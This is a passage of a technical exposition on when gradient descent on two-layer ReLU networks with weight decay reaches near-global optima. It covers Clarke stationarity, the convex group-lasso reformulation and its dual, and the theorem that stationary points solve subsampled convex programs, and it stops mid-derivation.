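# When gradient descent on two-layer neural networks stops near the global optimum

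## The training problem and what a guarantee would have to say

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training means choosing the weights so that the outputs come close to known answers on a set of examples. Even for a two-layer network, which has a single layer of hidden units between input and output, this problem is nonconvex, so the error as a function of the weights can have many valleys, with plateaus and passes between them. Gradient methods start from random weights and repeatedly adjust them to reduce the error. In general, they are only guaranteed to settle where the slope is zero, and the error there can be far above the minimum. Yet in practice they often end with an error close to the lowest possible.

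In *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, Kim and Pilanci (2024) proved a result that would partly explain this. For random data, and under an assumption about how training behaves, gradient methods end at a point whose loss is within a factor of order √log n of the optimum, where n is the number of training examples. To judge this result, we need to state the problem exactly and specify what "level" and "close" mean. The result covers only the training loss, so a network that nearly minimizes it can still do badly on new inputs.

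### The network and its loss

Each of the n training examples has an input vector of d numbers and a label, which is a single number. The inputs form the rows of an n × d matrix X, and the labels form a vector y of length n. The network has m hidden neurons, and m is called its width. Neuron j has a vector u_j of d input weights and one output weight α_j. Given an input x, it computes the inner product of x and u_j, applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as (z)₊ = max{z, 0}, and multiplies the result by α_j. The network adds up these values over all neurons, so its outputs on the training set form the vector Σ(Xu_j)₊α_j.

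The loss to minimize is

L(u, α) = ½‖Σ(Xu_j)₊α_j − y‖² + (β/2) Σ(‖u_j‖² + α_j²),

where both sums run over the m neurons and ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The first term is half the sum of squared errors. The second is weight decay, a penalty on large weights whose strength is the positive number β. The symbol p* stands for the global optimum, the lowest value L takes over all choices of weights. Setting every weight to zero gives a loss of ½‖y‖², so p* is never larger than that.

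Dividing u_j by some positive γ and multiplying α_j by the same γ leaves the output unchanged, so without weight decay every optimum belongs to a continuum of equally good ones. Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020), in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, point out that weight decay removes this continuum. Among these rescalings, the penalty ½(‖u_j‖² + α_j²) is smallest when ‖u_j‖ = |α_j|, because it is always at least ‖u_j‖·|α_j|, which rescaling doesn't change, with equality exactly when ‖u_j‖ = |α_j|.

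L is nonconvex because it contains the ReLU and multiplies one set of unknowns by another. But if the network is wide enough, a convex problem has the same optimal value, and we can use that problem to prove results about p*.

### Gradient descent and the places where it stops

The gradient ∇f(θ) of a function f at a point θ is the vector of its partial derivatives, and it points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent repeats the step θ ← θ − η∇f(θ), with a step size η > 0. A point is a local minimum if no nearby point has a lower value, and it is stationary, or critical, if the gradient there is zero. Every local minimum of a smooth function is stationary, but a stationary point can also be a local maximum or a saddle. At a saddle, f takes lower values in some nearby directions and higher values in others.

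Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) give a short textbook version of the basic convergence argument for smooth functions in *Mathematics of Data Science*. Suppose the gradient changes by at most M times the distance moved, and the step size η is at most 1/M. Then each step lowers f by at least (η/2)‖∇f(θ)‖². If f has a lower bound, the total descent is finite, so the squared gradient lengths have a finite sum and the gradients must shrink to zero. Any point on which the iterates accumulate is therefore stationary. If f is also convex, that point is a global minimum, since every stationary point of a convex function is one. Without convexity, the argument shows that the point is stationary but not how far its value of f is above the global minimum.

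The network loss breaks the smoothness assumption because it has a kink wherever an input is orthogonal to some u_j. Training can reach these kinks even though they fill no volume in the space of weights. In *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2024) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons on five examples by gradient descent, with squared loss, no weight decay and starting weights of order 10⁻⁶. The loss plateaued and dropped twice before training settled at a local minimum. By then, a group of neurons had become orthogonal to one of the inputs, so the network had moved between plateaus along a kink.

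### Stationarity at a kink

The standard repair replaces the gradient by a set. A locally Lipschitz function, one whose slope stays bounded near every point, has a gradient almost everywhere. Take all sequences of such differentiable points θ_i that approach θ, collect the limits of their gradients, and add every weighted average of those limits. The result is the Clarke subdifferential:

∂L(θ) = conv{ lim ∇L(θ_i) : θ_i → θ },

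where conv denotes the convex hull. Where L is smooth the set contains only the gradient. For the function |x| at x = 0 it is the interval from −1 to 1. A point is Clarke stationary if the zero vector belongs to ∂L(θ), and for ReLU networks "stationary" without further comment has this meaning.

This definition of stationarity is rather permissive. *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions* (Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2018) uses f(x) = (1 − max{x, 0})² as a simple example that earlier theory did not cover. Up to a factor of ½, this is the loss of a single neuron with input 1, label 1, output weight fixed at 1 and no weight decay. The function equals 1 for x ≤ 0, then falls with an initial slope of −2 to its minimum of 0 at x = 1. At x = 0 the Clarke subdifferential is the interval [−2, 0], which contains zero, so the point is stationary even though a small move to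 the right lowers the loss. Every point with x < 0 is a spurious local minimum, because no nearby point has a lower loss, yet the loss there is 1 and the global minimum is 0.

Wu and colleagues use a stricter notion, directional stationarity, which requires that no direction out of the point have a negative slope. This rules out x = 0 in the example. *Understanding Notions of Stationarity in Non-Smooth Optimization* (2020) explains that every local minimum is directionally stationary and every directionally stationary point is Clarke stationary, but the reverse implications can fail. The difference matters when combining a convergence theorem with a result about stationary points. A result about all Clarke stationary points applies whichever of these notions the convergence theorem uses, while a result about only directionally stationary points can't be applied directly if the training method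 is only known to reach Clarke stationary ones.

### What stochastic subgradient methods provably reach

Training software rarely computes the full gradient. It estimates it from a random part of the data, and at a kink it has to use some substitute. The stochastic subgradient method is the mathematical model of this. At step k it moves from θ_k to

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − a_k(g_k + ξ_k),

where g_k is any element of ∂L(θ_k), ξ_k is random noise and a_k is the step size. Before the work of Davis and colleagues, convergence theory covered smooth functions, convex functions and a modest generalization of these, and it left out ReLU networks altogether.

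Their theorem places three conditions on the training run. The step sizes must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as with 1/k. The noise must have mean zero given the past, and its variance must be bounded wherever the iterates stay in a bounded region. The iterates must also stay bounded. Under these conditions, with probability one, the loss values converge and every limit point of the iterates is Clarke stationary.

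The proof compares the jagged path of the iterates with a smooth curve z(t) whose velocity always lies in −∂L(z(t)). As the steps shrink and the noise averages out, the path follows such curves more and more closely. Along the curve, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared distance from zero to ∂L(z(t)), so it keeps falling until that distance is zero. The loss need not fall this way for an arbitrary Lipschitz function, but Davis and colleagues show that it does whenever the graph of the function splits into finitely many smooth pieces that fit together regularly. They state a corollary for deep networks with ReLU units and squared loss. The corollary does not include weight decay, but the general theorem still applies to L above because L consists of finitely many polynomial pieces.

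This result is solid, but it assumes that the iterates stay bounded, and its condition on the squared step sizes rules out constant steps, which are common in practice. It also gives no rate of convergence. Kornowski (2026), in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, recalls that on the worst Lipschitz functions a method may need exponentially many steps in the number of variables to get near a point with a small subgradient. Smooth functions need only about 1/ε² steps to reach a gradient of length ε. For Lipschitz functions, the number of steps becomes reasonable under a weaker target, which requires only that some average of gradients taken within distance δ of the point have length at most ε. Kornowski proves that the known bound for reaching this target, of order 1/(δε³) gradient evaluations, is the best possible. These are worst cases over all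 Lipschitz functions, and network losses may well be easier to optimize.

The theorem also does not guarantee convergence to a local minimum. In *Nonminimizing Attraction of Stochastic Subgradient Methods on Semialgebraic Functions*, Li (2026) constructed a function of two variables that refutes a natural conjecture: that noise in every direction pushes the iterates off saddles of functions with kinks, as it does for typical smooth functions. From an open set of starting points, and for every noise sequence bounded by a chosen size, the iterates converge to the origin, which is Clarke stationary but has directions of steady descent leading out of it. The iterates cycle near four points whose distances from the origin are proportional to the current step size, so the cycle contracts onto the origin as the steps shrink. The gradient never becomes small. Li designed the function for this purpose,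 so the example shows that the general theory cannot rule out this behavior, but not how often it occurs with a network's training loss.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Gradient descent works on two-layer networks" can mean at least three things.

A guarantee can be a claim that the method converges to a stationary point, like the theorem of Davis and colleagues. That theorem does not bound the loss at the limit, and in a finite run even a tiny gradient is weak evidence that the loss is near its infimum. Bandeira and colleagues give the example f(x) = ε log(1 + eˣ), whose slope is below ε everywhere. With ε = 0.001 and x = 1000, the value is about 1 and the slope is about 0.001, but the infimum is 0.

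A guarantee can be a claim about the landscape alone, independent of any algorithm, that no bad stationary points exist. For the loss L, the claim in its full strength is false because the all-zero network is stationary for every data set, every width and every β, with loss ½‖y‖². The derivative with respect to u_j carries a factor α_j, the derivative with respect to α_j carries a factor (Xu_j)₊, and the penalty contributes βu_j and βα_j. All of these vanish as the weights go to zero, on every side of every kink. Theorems about the landscape therefore have to be restricted to local minima, or claim something weaker still, and applying them to training requires a separate reason to believe that training ends at a local minimum.

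A guarantee can also say that the loss at the point training reaches is close to p*. This is what a user cares about, and Kim and Pilanci make this kind of statement. A convergence theorem and a strong enough landscape theorem would together imply it. It can also hold when the landscape has many bad stationary points, provided that training from a random start does not end at them.

"Close" also needs a definition. Two options are the additive gap, L(θ) − p*, and the approximation factor, L(θ)/p*. Doubling the loss function doubles the gap but doesn't change the factor, because the factor does not depend on units. Kim and Pilanci bound the factor by C√(log 2n) for some constant C ≥ 1. The √(log 2n) term grows slowly, from about 2.8 at a thousand examples to about 3.8 at a million.

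How informative such a bound is depends on p*. If the network can fit the labels exactly with weights whose squares sum to R, then p* ≤ βR/2, so p* goes to zero with β. If the bound's factor is fixed, the gap goes to zero as well, as Kim and Pilanci remark. Strong weight decay can make the bound uninformative. The all-zero network ignores its input and has loss ½‖y‖², so it satisfies the guarantee whenever p* is more than ½‖y‖² divided by the guaranteed factor.

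### One neuron, two stationary points

All of this is visible in the smallest possible case, one example and one neuron. Take X = 1, y = 1 and β = ½, so that

L(u, α) = ½((u)₊α − 1)² + ¼(u² + α²).

Wang and colleagues plot the same function, multiplied by two, to illustrate the convex reformulation.

If u is zero or negative, the neuron is switched off and the loss is ½ + ¼(u² + α²), which is at least 0.5. If u is positive, write t = uα for the output. The penalty is at least ½|t|, with equality when u = |α|. A negative t gives a higher loss than t = 0, so the best loss is the minimum of ½(t − 1)² + ½t over t ≥ 0. The minimum is at t = ½, which gives p* = 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375, attained at u = α = 1/√2. The optimal network outputs ½ where the label is 1, because a closer fit would increase the weight decay penalty by more than it reduced the error.

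The all-zero network is stationary, as always, and its loss is 0.5. The only other stationary point is u = α = 1/√2. For u > 0, setting both derivatives to zero gives only this point. For u < 0, the gradient (u/2, α/2) is never zero. On the kink u = 0 with α ≠ 0, the derivative with respect to α is α/2 from both sides, so no average of the gradients from the two sides is zero.

At the all-zero network the gap is 0.125 and the factor is 4/3, values that seem tolerable only because of the chosen β. For any β between 0 and 1, the same calculation gives p* = β − β²/2, while the all-zero network remains stationary at 0.5.

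| β | p* | gap at the all-zero network | factor at the all-zero network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.405 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.490 | 50 |

The approximation factor grows without limit as β shrinks, even though n is 1 throughout the table. So no theorem can bound the factor at every stationary point by a constant or by any function of n alone.

Gradient descent can converge to the all-zero network even though it is a saddle. The loss there is 0.5, and moving along u = α = s for small s > 0 lowers it to 0.5 − ½s² + ½s⁴. For twice differentiable functions whose gradient is Lipschitz, gradient descent with a small step avoids saddles with such downward curvature from almost every start. This loss is not covered because it has a kink at u = 0. If u starts negative, each step multiplies both weights by 1 − η/2, so for any step size η below 2 they shrink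 towards zero and u never changes sign. Every start in the half-plane u < 0 therefore converges to the saddle. On that side of the kink, the loss increases in every direction away from the all-zero network. It decreases only in directions with u > 0, which the iterates never reach.

A stationary point can be bad, and plain gradient descent from a random start can find it with probability at least one half. Any theorem that guarantees a loss near p* must therefore assume something beyond stationarity. If the example had m neurons instead of one, with starting signs drawn independently, all of them would begin switched off with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so a wide network with a random start is unlikely to fail this way. Other failures remain possible, since training even a single ReLU neuron to optimality is NP-hard for worst-case data. Kim and Pilanci therefore also assume that the entries of X are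 independent standard Gaussian numbers, with n/d held at a constant of at least 1. Their other assumption concerns each neuron's activation pattern, which is the record of which training examples switch it on. They assume that only a randomly chosen portion of the initial patterns, less than half, changes between the random start and convergence.

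## The exact convex program for ReLU networks

In *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, Pilanci and Ergen (2020) constructed the convex problem whose optimum equals p* when the network is wide enough. The problem has finitely many variables, and Kim and Pilanci's bound depends on it.

Earlier convex formulations needed infinitely many variables. In *Convex Neural Networks*, Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues (2006) considered a network that contains every possible hidden neuron. Only the output weights are learned, and the loss is convex in them. If the penalty is the sum of their absolute values, most of the weights are zero at the optimum. For the hinge loss, a common classification loss, they showed that n + 1 neurons suffice for n training examples. Their algorithm adds neurons one at a time, but finding the best neuron to add is a nonconvex problem, and for neurons with a hard threshold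 it is NP-hard as the input dimension grows. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, Bach (2014) developed the infinite-width theory for ReLU networks and analyzed how well they generalize, but found no polynomial-time way to add neurons that preserved the statistical guarantees. Pilanci and Ergen needed only finitely many variables, because n examples can distinguish only finitely many kinds of ReLU neuron.

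### From neurons to cones

The first step is the rescaling from the previous section, which brings each neuron's penalty down to β‖u_j‖·|α_j|. One vector and one sign therefore describe the neuron completely. Let z_j = |α_j|u_j, and let s_j be the sign of α_j. A nonnegative factor passes through the ReLU unchanged, so the neuron contributes s_j(Xz_j)₊ to the outputs and β‖z_j‖ to the penalty, and

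p* = min ½‖Σ s_j(Xz_j)₊ − y‖² + β Σ‖z_j‖,

where the minimum runs over all vectors z_j and all signs s_j. Weight decay has turned from a sum of squares into a sum of lengths. The problem is still nonconvex because of the ReLU and the signs.

The second step deals with the ReLU. Whether example i switches a neuron on depends only on the sign of x_iᵀu, where x_i is the i-th input. The activation pattern of a weight vector u is the diagonal matrix D whose i-th entry is 1 if x_iᵀu ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. As u ranges over all vectors, only finitely many patterns D₁, …, D_P occur. The weight vectors that fit pattern D_i form the set

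C_i = {u : (2D_i − I)Xu ≥ 0}.

The matrix 2D_i − I has a +1 for each example that is on and a −1 for each that is off, so the condition requires x_kᵀu ≥ 0 for examples that are on and x_kᵀu ≤ 0 for those that are off. C_i is a convex cone, so it contains the sum of any two of its members and every nonnegative multiple of each. Zeger and Pilanci (2026) call it an activation chamber in their survey of this line of work, *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning*. The ReLU is linear inside C_i, where (Xu)₊ = D_iXu.

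The third step merges neurons. If z and z′ lie in the same cone C_i and have the same output sign, together they contribute D_iXz + D_iXz′ = D_iX(z + z′), up to that sign. Since z + z′ also lies in C_i, a single neuron with this vector and the same sign gives the same output as the pair on every training example, although it may behave differently on new inputs. By the triangle inequality, its penalty β‖z + z′‖ is at most β‖z‖ + β‖z′‖. Merging therefore never raises the loss, and lowers it unless the two vectors point in the same direction. So a network needs at most one neuron for each cone and sign, or 2P neurons in total.

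### The program and why it is exact

Now give each cone two vectors: v_i for the neuron with a positive output weight and w_i for the one with a negative output weight, either of which may be zero. The full convex program is

minimize ½‖Σ D_iX(v_i − w_i) − y‖² + β Σ(‖v_i‖ + ‖w_i‖)

subject to (2D_i − I)Xv_i ≥ 0 and (2D_i − I)Xw_i ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, P.

The problem is convex because the predictions inside the squared error are linear in the unknowns, lengths are convex functions, and the constraints are linear inequalities. The constraints keep each vector in its own cone. Without them, a term D_iXv_i could be negative on an example that D_i marks as on, and no ReLU neuron with a positive output weight can produce a negative value.

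Statisticians call this objective the group lasso, a regression method in which the variables come in blocks and the penalty is the sum of the blocks' lengths. This penalty sets most blocks exactly to zero. Moving a block away from zero immediately adds β per unit of length to the objective, so the optimum leaves the block at zero unless the squared error falls at least that fast. A squared penalty barely grows near zero, so it does not have this effect. Here each block is a potential neuron, so weight decay selects neurons even though it looks like a penalty that only shrinks them.

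Two comparisons show that the program has the right optimal value. Any network, of any width, becomes a feasible point of the program after rescaling and merging, and its loss does not rise on the way. The program's optimum is therefore at most p*. In the other direction, any feasible point gives a network. Each nonzero v_i becomes the neuron

u = v_i/√‖v_i‖, α = √‖v_i‖,

and each nonzero w_i becomes a neuron of the same form with α = −√‖w_i‖. Both weights of the neuron then have length √‖v_i‖, so its weight decay penalty is β‖v_i‖, exactly as in the program, and the outputs agree too. If the network has room for all the nonzero blocks of an optimal solution, p* is at most the program's optimum, and the two values are equal. This argument by merging is close to that of Wang and colleagues. Pilanci and Ergen's original proof went through duality, and it covers any convex loss in place of the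 squared error.

The change of variables removes the bad stationary point from the previous section's example of a network with one neuron and one training example. For that network, the convex program minimizes ½(v − w − 1)² + β(v + w) over v, w ≥ 0. With β = ½, the optimum is v = ½ and w = 0, which maps back to the optimal network found there. At v = w = 0 the objective has slope −½ in the direction of v, so the origin is not a stationary point of the convex program. In the original weights, v is the product uα. Moving from zero to u = α = s changes v by only s², so the same descent appears as the curvature term −½s², the slope is zero, and the all-zero network is stationary.

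### How wide the network must be

The equality holds only if the network is wide enough. Let m* be the smallest number of nonzero blocks in any optimal solution of the full convex program. A network of width m ≥ m* can represent a solution with m* nonzero blocks. If m < m*, the best network has a strictly higher loss than the program's optimum, because a network that matched the optimum would give an optimal solution with fewer than m* nonzero blocks.

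The number of neurons can matter a lot even with two training examples. Suppose the inputs are the numbers 1 and −1, both labels are 1, and β = 0.1. No single ReLU neuron can be on for both inputs, so one neuron can fit only one label, and the other adds 0.5 to the loss. The lowest loss for m = 1 is therefore 0.5 + 0.095 = 0.595. Two neurons can fit one label each, for a total loss of 0.19, which is also the optimum of the convex program, so m* = 2.

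The number P of patterns can be very large, but m* is at most n + 1. Let ŷ be the vector of outputs of an optimal network with vectors z_j, and let T = Σ‖z_j‖ be their total length. Each neuron's contribution per unit of length is a vector a_j = s_j(Xz_j)₊/‖z_j‖ with n entries, and ŷ = Σ‖z_j‖a_j. So ŷ/T is a weighted average of the a_j. By Carathéodory's theorem, a weighted average of points in n-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most n + 1 of them. Keeping only those neurons, and setting their lengths to T times the new weights, gives a network with the same outputs and total length, and hence the same loss. Bach lowers the bound to n by using a version of the theorem for cones.

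This bound guarantees that a small optimal network exists, but it doesn't identify its activation patterns. Finding them is the expensive part.

### Counting the patterns

Each example x_i defines a hyperplane x_iᵀu = 0 in the space of weight vectors, and all n hyperplanes pass through the origin. The cones C_i are the regions into which they cut the space. In the plane, n distinct lines through the origin make 2n sectors. In general, if X has rank r, then

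P ≤ 2 Σ (n − 1 choose k) ≤ 2r(e(n − 1)/r)^r,

where k runs from 0 to r − 1 and the second bound assumes r ≤ n. The rank appears in place of the dimension d because a change in u that is orthogonal to every input leaves Xu unchanged. When the hyperplanes are in general position, the first inequality is an equality. Special positions give fewer patterns. Zeger and Pilanci use the inputs (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0), of which the first two define the same line, so there are four patterns instead of six.

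For 100 examples in general position, a data matrix of rank 2 gives 200 patterns, and one of rank 10 gives about 3.8 × 10¹². If the rank equals the number of examples n, there are 2ⁿ patterns, so for every subset of the examples, some neuron responds to exactly that subset.

The full program has 2dP variables and 2nP linear inequalities. Pilanci and Ergen estimate that a standard interior-point method, a general-purpose algorithm for convex problems, solves it in time of order d³r³(n/r)^{3r}. This is polynomial in n at fixed rank, but the exponent is large even at moderate rank. At rank 10, the number of examples is raised to the thirtieth power. The earlier exact method they cite searches over the patterns of all m neurons jointly and takes order 2^m·n^{dm} steps, so removing m from the exponent is a large theoretical gain. Zeger and Pilanci add that, without weight decay, training can be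 NP-hard even for fixed d if the network is too narrow.

At full rank, r = d, the time needed to solve the program is exponential in the dimension. Kim and Pilanci's theorem is about this case, since it assumes a constant ratio n/d and Gaussian inputs, which have full rank with probability one. As n grows, d grows in proportion and the number of patterns grows exponentially, so the full program is too large to write out except for small problems. A proof can still use it as a reference point, and a solver can work with a random selection of the patterns instead.

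### The dual problem

A convex minimization problem comes with a dual, a maximization problem whose feasible points give lower bounds on the minimum. For the training problem the dual has one unknown per training example, collected in a vector λ:

maximize −½‖λ‖² + λᵀy subject to |λᵀ(Xu)₊| ≤ β for every u with ‖u‖ = 1.

Weak duality is the fact that every λ satisfying the constraint gives a lower bound on the loss of every network, whatever its width. To see this, take any network with outputs ŷ. For each neuron, the constraint gives β‖u_j‖·|α_j| ≥ λᵀ(Xu_j)₊α_j. Adding over the neurons shows that the whole penalty is at least λᵀŷ. The loss is therefore at least

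½‖ŷ − y‖² + λᵀŷ = ½‖ŷ − y‖² + λᵀ(ŷ − y) + λᵀy ≥ −½‖λ‖² + λᵀy,

where the last step holds because ½‖r‖² + λᵀr is never below −½‖λ‖² for any vector r. A λ used in this way is a dual certificate. Anyone who has one can bound the distance of a trained network from p* without knowing p*, though checking the constraint means searching over all unit vectors u.

By strong duality, the best of these lower bounds, the dual maximum, equals the optimum of the full convex program, and so equals p* when m ≥ m*. An optimal λ is the vector of residuals y − ŷ at the program's solution. Adding a tiny neuron of length t in direction u raises the penalty by at most βt and, with the better choice of sign, lowers the squared-error term by about t|λᵀ(Xu)₊|. At an optimum no such addition can lower the loss, so the residuals satisfy the dual constraint. Scaling all the existing blocks up or down together can't lower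 the loss either, so its derivative along that scaling is zero, which gives β Σ(‖v_i‖ + ‖w_i‖) = λᵀŷ. The loss is then ½‖λ‖² + λᵀŷ. Substituting ŷ = y − λ turns this into −½‖λ‖² + λᵀy, the dual objective.

Pilanci and Ergen worked in the opposite direction, from the dual to the convex program. For fixed input weights the problem is convex in the output weights, so they replaced it by its dual and then swapped the order of minimization and maximization, which gives the lower bound above. The dual constraint covers infinitely many vectors u, but on each cone λᵀ(Xu)₊ equals the linear function λᵀD_iXu, so the constraint splits into finitely many convex conditions for each sign, one per pattern. Taking the dual again gives the full convex program. Mapping its solution back to neurons gives a network that reaches the same value, so the lower bound is tight.

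The dual objective equals ½‖y‖² − ½‖y − λ‖², so the optimal λ is the point closest to y in the set the constraints allow. That set is closed and convex, so there is only one closest point. All optimal networks therefore have the same residuals and outputs on the training set, even when their weights differ. In the one-example problem, the constraint reduces to |λ| ≤ β. For β up to 1, the maximum of λ − ½λ² under this constraint is β − β²/2, which matches the formula for p* found earlier by minimizing over the weights.

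The dual also clarifies what an approximation factor means when weight decay is weak. Suppose some network fits the labels exactly, and let T₀ be the smallest total length Σ‖z_j‖ of any network that does. Pilanci and Ergen show that p*/β tends to T₀ as β goes to zero. Since p* ≤ βT₀, a network with loss at most K·p* has a squared-error term of at most KβT₀ and a total length of at most KT₀. When β is small, such a network therefore fits the data almost exactly, and K mainly limits how much larger its weights are than necessary.

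### Three examples in the plane

Wang and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. The inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the labels are 1, 0 and 0, and β = 0.1. Three lines through the origin cut the plane of weight vectors u = (a, b) into six cones. For each row, the last column of the table gives the convex program's optimum when only that row's pattern is available and both output signs are allowed.

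| Pattern (diagonal of D) | Cone | Value of (Xu)₊ | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | a ≤ 0, b ≤ 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0.500 |
| 0, 1, 0 | b ≥ 0, a + b ≤ 0 | (0, b, 0) | 0.500 |
| 0, 1, 1 | a ≤ 0, a + b ≥ 0 | (0, b, a + b) | 0.500 |
| 1, 0, 0 | a ≥ 0, a + b ≤ 0 | (a, 0, 0) | 0.131 |
| 1, 0, 1 | b ≤ 0, a + b ≥ 0 | (a, 0, a + b) | 0.129 |
| 1, 1, 1 | a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 | (a, b, a + b) | 0.257 |

The first three patterns are off for the only example with a nonzero label, so neurons with those patterns cannot improve on the all-zero network. A neuron with the pattern 1, 0, 0 can fit the first label without affecting the output on the other two examples, but it needs b ≤ −a to stay off for (1, 1), which makes its weight vector longer. A neuron with the pattern 1, 0, 1 has a slightly shorter weight vector but produces a small error on the third example.

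For that pattern and a positive output weight, the program minimizes

½(a − 1)² + ½(a + b)² + 0.1√(a² + b²).

Setting both derivatives to zero gives a ≈ 0.859 and b ≈ −0.791. This point lies inside the cone and matches the block (0.86, −0.79) that Wang and colleagues report. The network's outputs are about 0.859, 0 and 0.068. The squared-error term is 0.0123 and the block has length 1.167, so the loss is 0.0123 + 0.1167 = 0.1290.

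The dual proves that no combination of patterns does better. The residuals are λ ≈ (0.141, 0, −0.068), and the constraint concerns the quantity

0.141(a)₊ − 0.068(a + b)₊

over unit vectors (a, b). Its largest value is 0.1, reached exactly in the direction of the optimal block, and its smallest is −0.068, so λ is feasible. The neighboring cone with pattern 1, 0, 0 comes very close to the limit, at 0.0999. The dual objective is −0.0123 + 0.1413 = 0.1290, equal to the loss, so p* ≈ 0.129 for every width m ≥ 1.

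Dividing the block by the square root of its length, √1.167 ≈ 1.080, recovers the neuron, with u ≈ (0.795, −0.732) and α ≈ 1.080. One neuron is enough here, so m* = 1, below the general bound of n + 1 = 4.

A wider network can reach the same loss by splitting this neuron (u, α) into several scaled copies (√γ_j·u, √γ_j·α), where the nonnegative shares γ_j add up to 1. The split changes neither the outputs nor the penalty. Wang and colleagues prove that, for m ≥ m*, every optimal network comes from an optimal solution of the convex program by splitting neurons in this way and reordering them. In the three-point example, all optimal networks therefore consist of scaled copies of one neuron, plus any neurons whose weights are all zero. Wang and colleagues also ran gradient descent on the original loss with five neurons. In both trials, every vector α_ju_j ended on the segment between zero and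 the optimal block, so gradient descent had found a global optimum.

Gradient descent does not always reach p*, even when the network is wide enough and the program is tiny. Pilanci and Ergen trained networks on five points on a line, at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with labels 1, −1, 1, 1 and −1. With a constant second input that acts as a bias, there are ten patterns, and the full program has only 40 variables. They ran stochastic gradient descent from ten random starts at each of the widths 8, 15 and 50. All three widths exceed n + 1 = 6, so a network with loss p* existed at each. Yet runs at width 8 got stuck above p*, and more runs reached it as the width increased.

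## What a stationary point optimizes

Wang and colleagues proved that every Clarke stationary point of L, even one above p*, corresponds to a global optimum of a smaller convex program containing only the patterns of the network's own neurons. The theorem holds for every data set, every width and every positive β. For a given data set and β, how far a stationary point is above p* therefore depends only on which patterns its neurons have.

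### Conditions on a single neuron

Let λ = y − ŷ be the residuals at a stationary point, and let (u, α) be one of its neurons. Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero gives two equations:

βα = λᵀ(Xu)₊ and βu = α Σ g_iλ_ix_i.

Here g_i is the slope of the ReLU at x_iᵀu. It is 1 if x_iᵀu > 0, 0 if x_iᵀu < 0, and some number between 0 and 1 if x_iᵀu = 0, where the ReLU has its kink.

In the last case, the usual chain rule can fail at kinks. *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* (Tian and So, 2023) illustrates this with the function |x| − |x|. It is zero everywhere, so its only subgradient at 0 is 0, but treating the two terms separately gives the interval from −2 to 2. Similarly, choosing each g_i freely can give a set larger than the true Clarke subdifferential. This set always contains the true subdifferential, so every stationary point satisfies the two equations for some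 choice of the g_i, but some solutions may not be stationary.

Taking the inner product of the second equation with u removes the examples with x_iᵀu = 0, whatever their g_i, and gives β‖u‖² = αλᵀ(Xu)₊. The right-hand side equals βα² by the first equation, so ‖u‖ = |α| for every neuron at a stationary point. Wang and colleagues call a network with this property scaled. In such a network, if either u or α is zero for a neuron, the other is too.

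### Nearly minimal networks

The on/off patterns of the previous section are too coarse for neurons on a kink, so Wang and colleagues also use three-way patterns, which they call trichotomies. A three-way pattern marks each example as on if x_iᵀu > 0, off if x_iᵀu < 0, and zero if x_iᵀu = 0. There are at most 3ⁿ of these patterns, and usually far fewer. In the three-point example from the previous section, three lines cut the plane into six open sectors, six rays and the origin, which gives 13 of the 27 conceivable patterns.

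A scaled network is *minimal* if no two of its nonzero neurons share both a three-way pattern and an output sign. It is *nearly minimal* if any two nonzero neurons that share a pattern and a sign point in the same direction. The only difference is that a nearly minimal network may contain split neurons. Merging the pieces of each split neuron gives a minimal network, and Wang and colleagues construct a continuous path from the nearly minimal network to the minimal one along which the loss stays constant.

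Wang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that every Clarke stationary point is nearly minimal. They argue by contradiction. Suppose two neurons have the same pattern and sign but different directions. If no example is on a kink, moving both neurons' vectors |α|u slightly toward their average keeps the outputs fixed and lowers the penalty at a positive rate, for the same reasons as merging did in the previous section. The loss then has a descent direction, so the point was not stationary. If some examples are on kinks, the proof applies the same argument at the nearby differentiable points that define the Clarke subdifferential.

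The two equations also give a shorter proof. For a nonzero neuron with α > 0, the vector u/α has length 1. Call it û. Dividing the second equation by α gives

βû = Σ_on λ_ix_i + Σ_zero g_iλ_ix_i.

Since û is orthogonal to every example in the second sum, projecting both sides onto the subspace orthogonal to those examples removes that sum and leaves û unchanged. So û depends only on the residuals and the pattern, and two neurons with the same pattern and the same output weight sign must have the same direction. For a negative output weight, the formula gives the opposite direction, whose pattern has on and off exchanged. A stationary network therefore never has two nonzero neurons with the same pattern and opposite output weight signs.

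The gradient descent trials on the three-point example fit this description, since all five neurons ended on a single segment. But being nearly minimal does not limit the loss. Any single neuron with ‖u‖ = |α| is a minimal network, and so is the all-zero network.

### The program behind a stationary point

To derive a result about the loss, Wang and colleagues write the convex program with three-way patterns. Each pattern keeps the two blocks v and w and the inequalities for examples that are on or off. Examples marked zero must satisfy x_iᵀv = 0 and x_iᵀw = 0. A program that includes all three-way patterns has the same optimum as the full convex program, because the additional cones are only faces of the old ones.

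A subsampled program keeps only some of the patterns. Each stationary point defines one such program, whose patterns are exactly the three-way patterns of the neurons at that point. After merging, each neuron with α > 0 becomes a block v = αu, and each neuron with α < 0 becomes a block w = |α|u. Theorem 3 of Wang and colleagues states that these blocks form a global optimum of the program.

The proof compares two sets of conditions. For a convex problem with linear constraints, a feasible point is a global optimum if it satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which balance the slope of the objective against forces from the constraints. For a nonzero block v, the balance is

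βv/‖v‖ = Σ_on (λ_i + ζ_i)x_i − Σ_off ζ_ix_i + Σ_zero ξ_ix_i.

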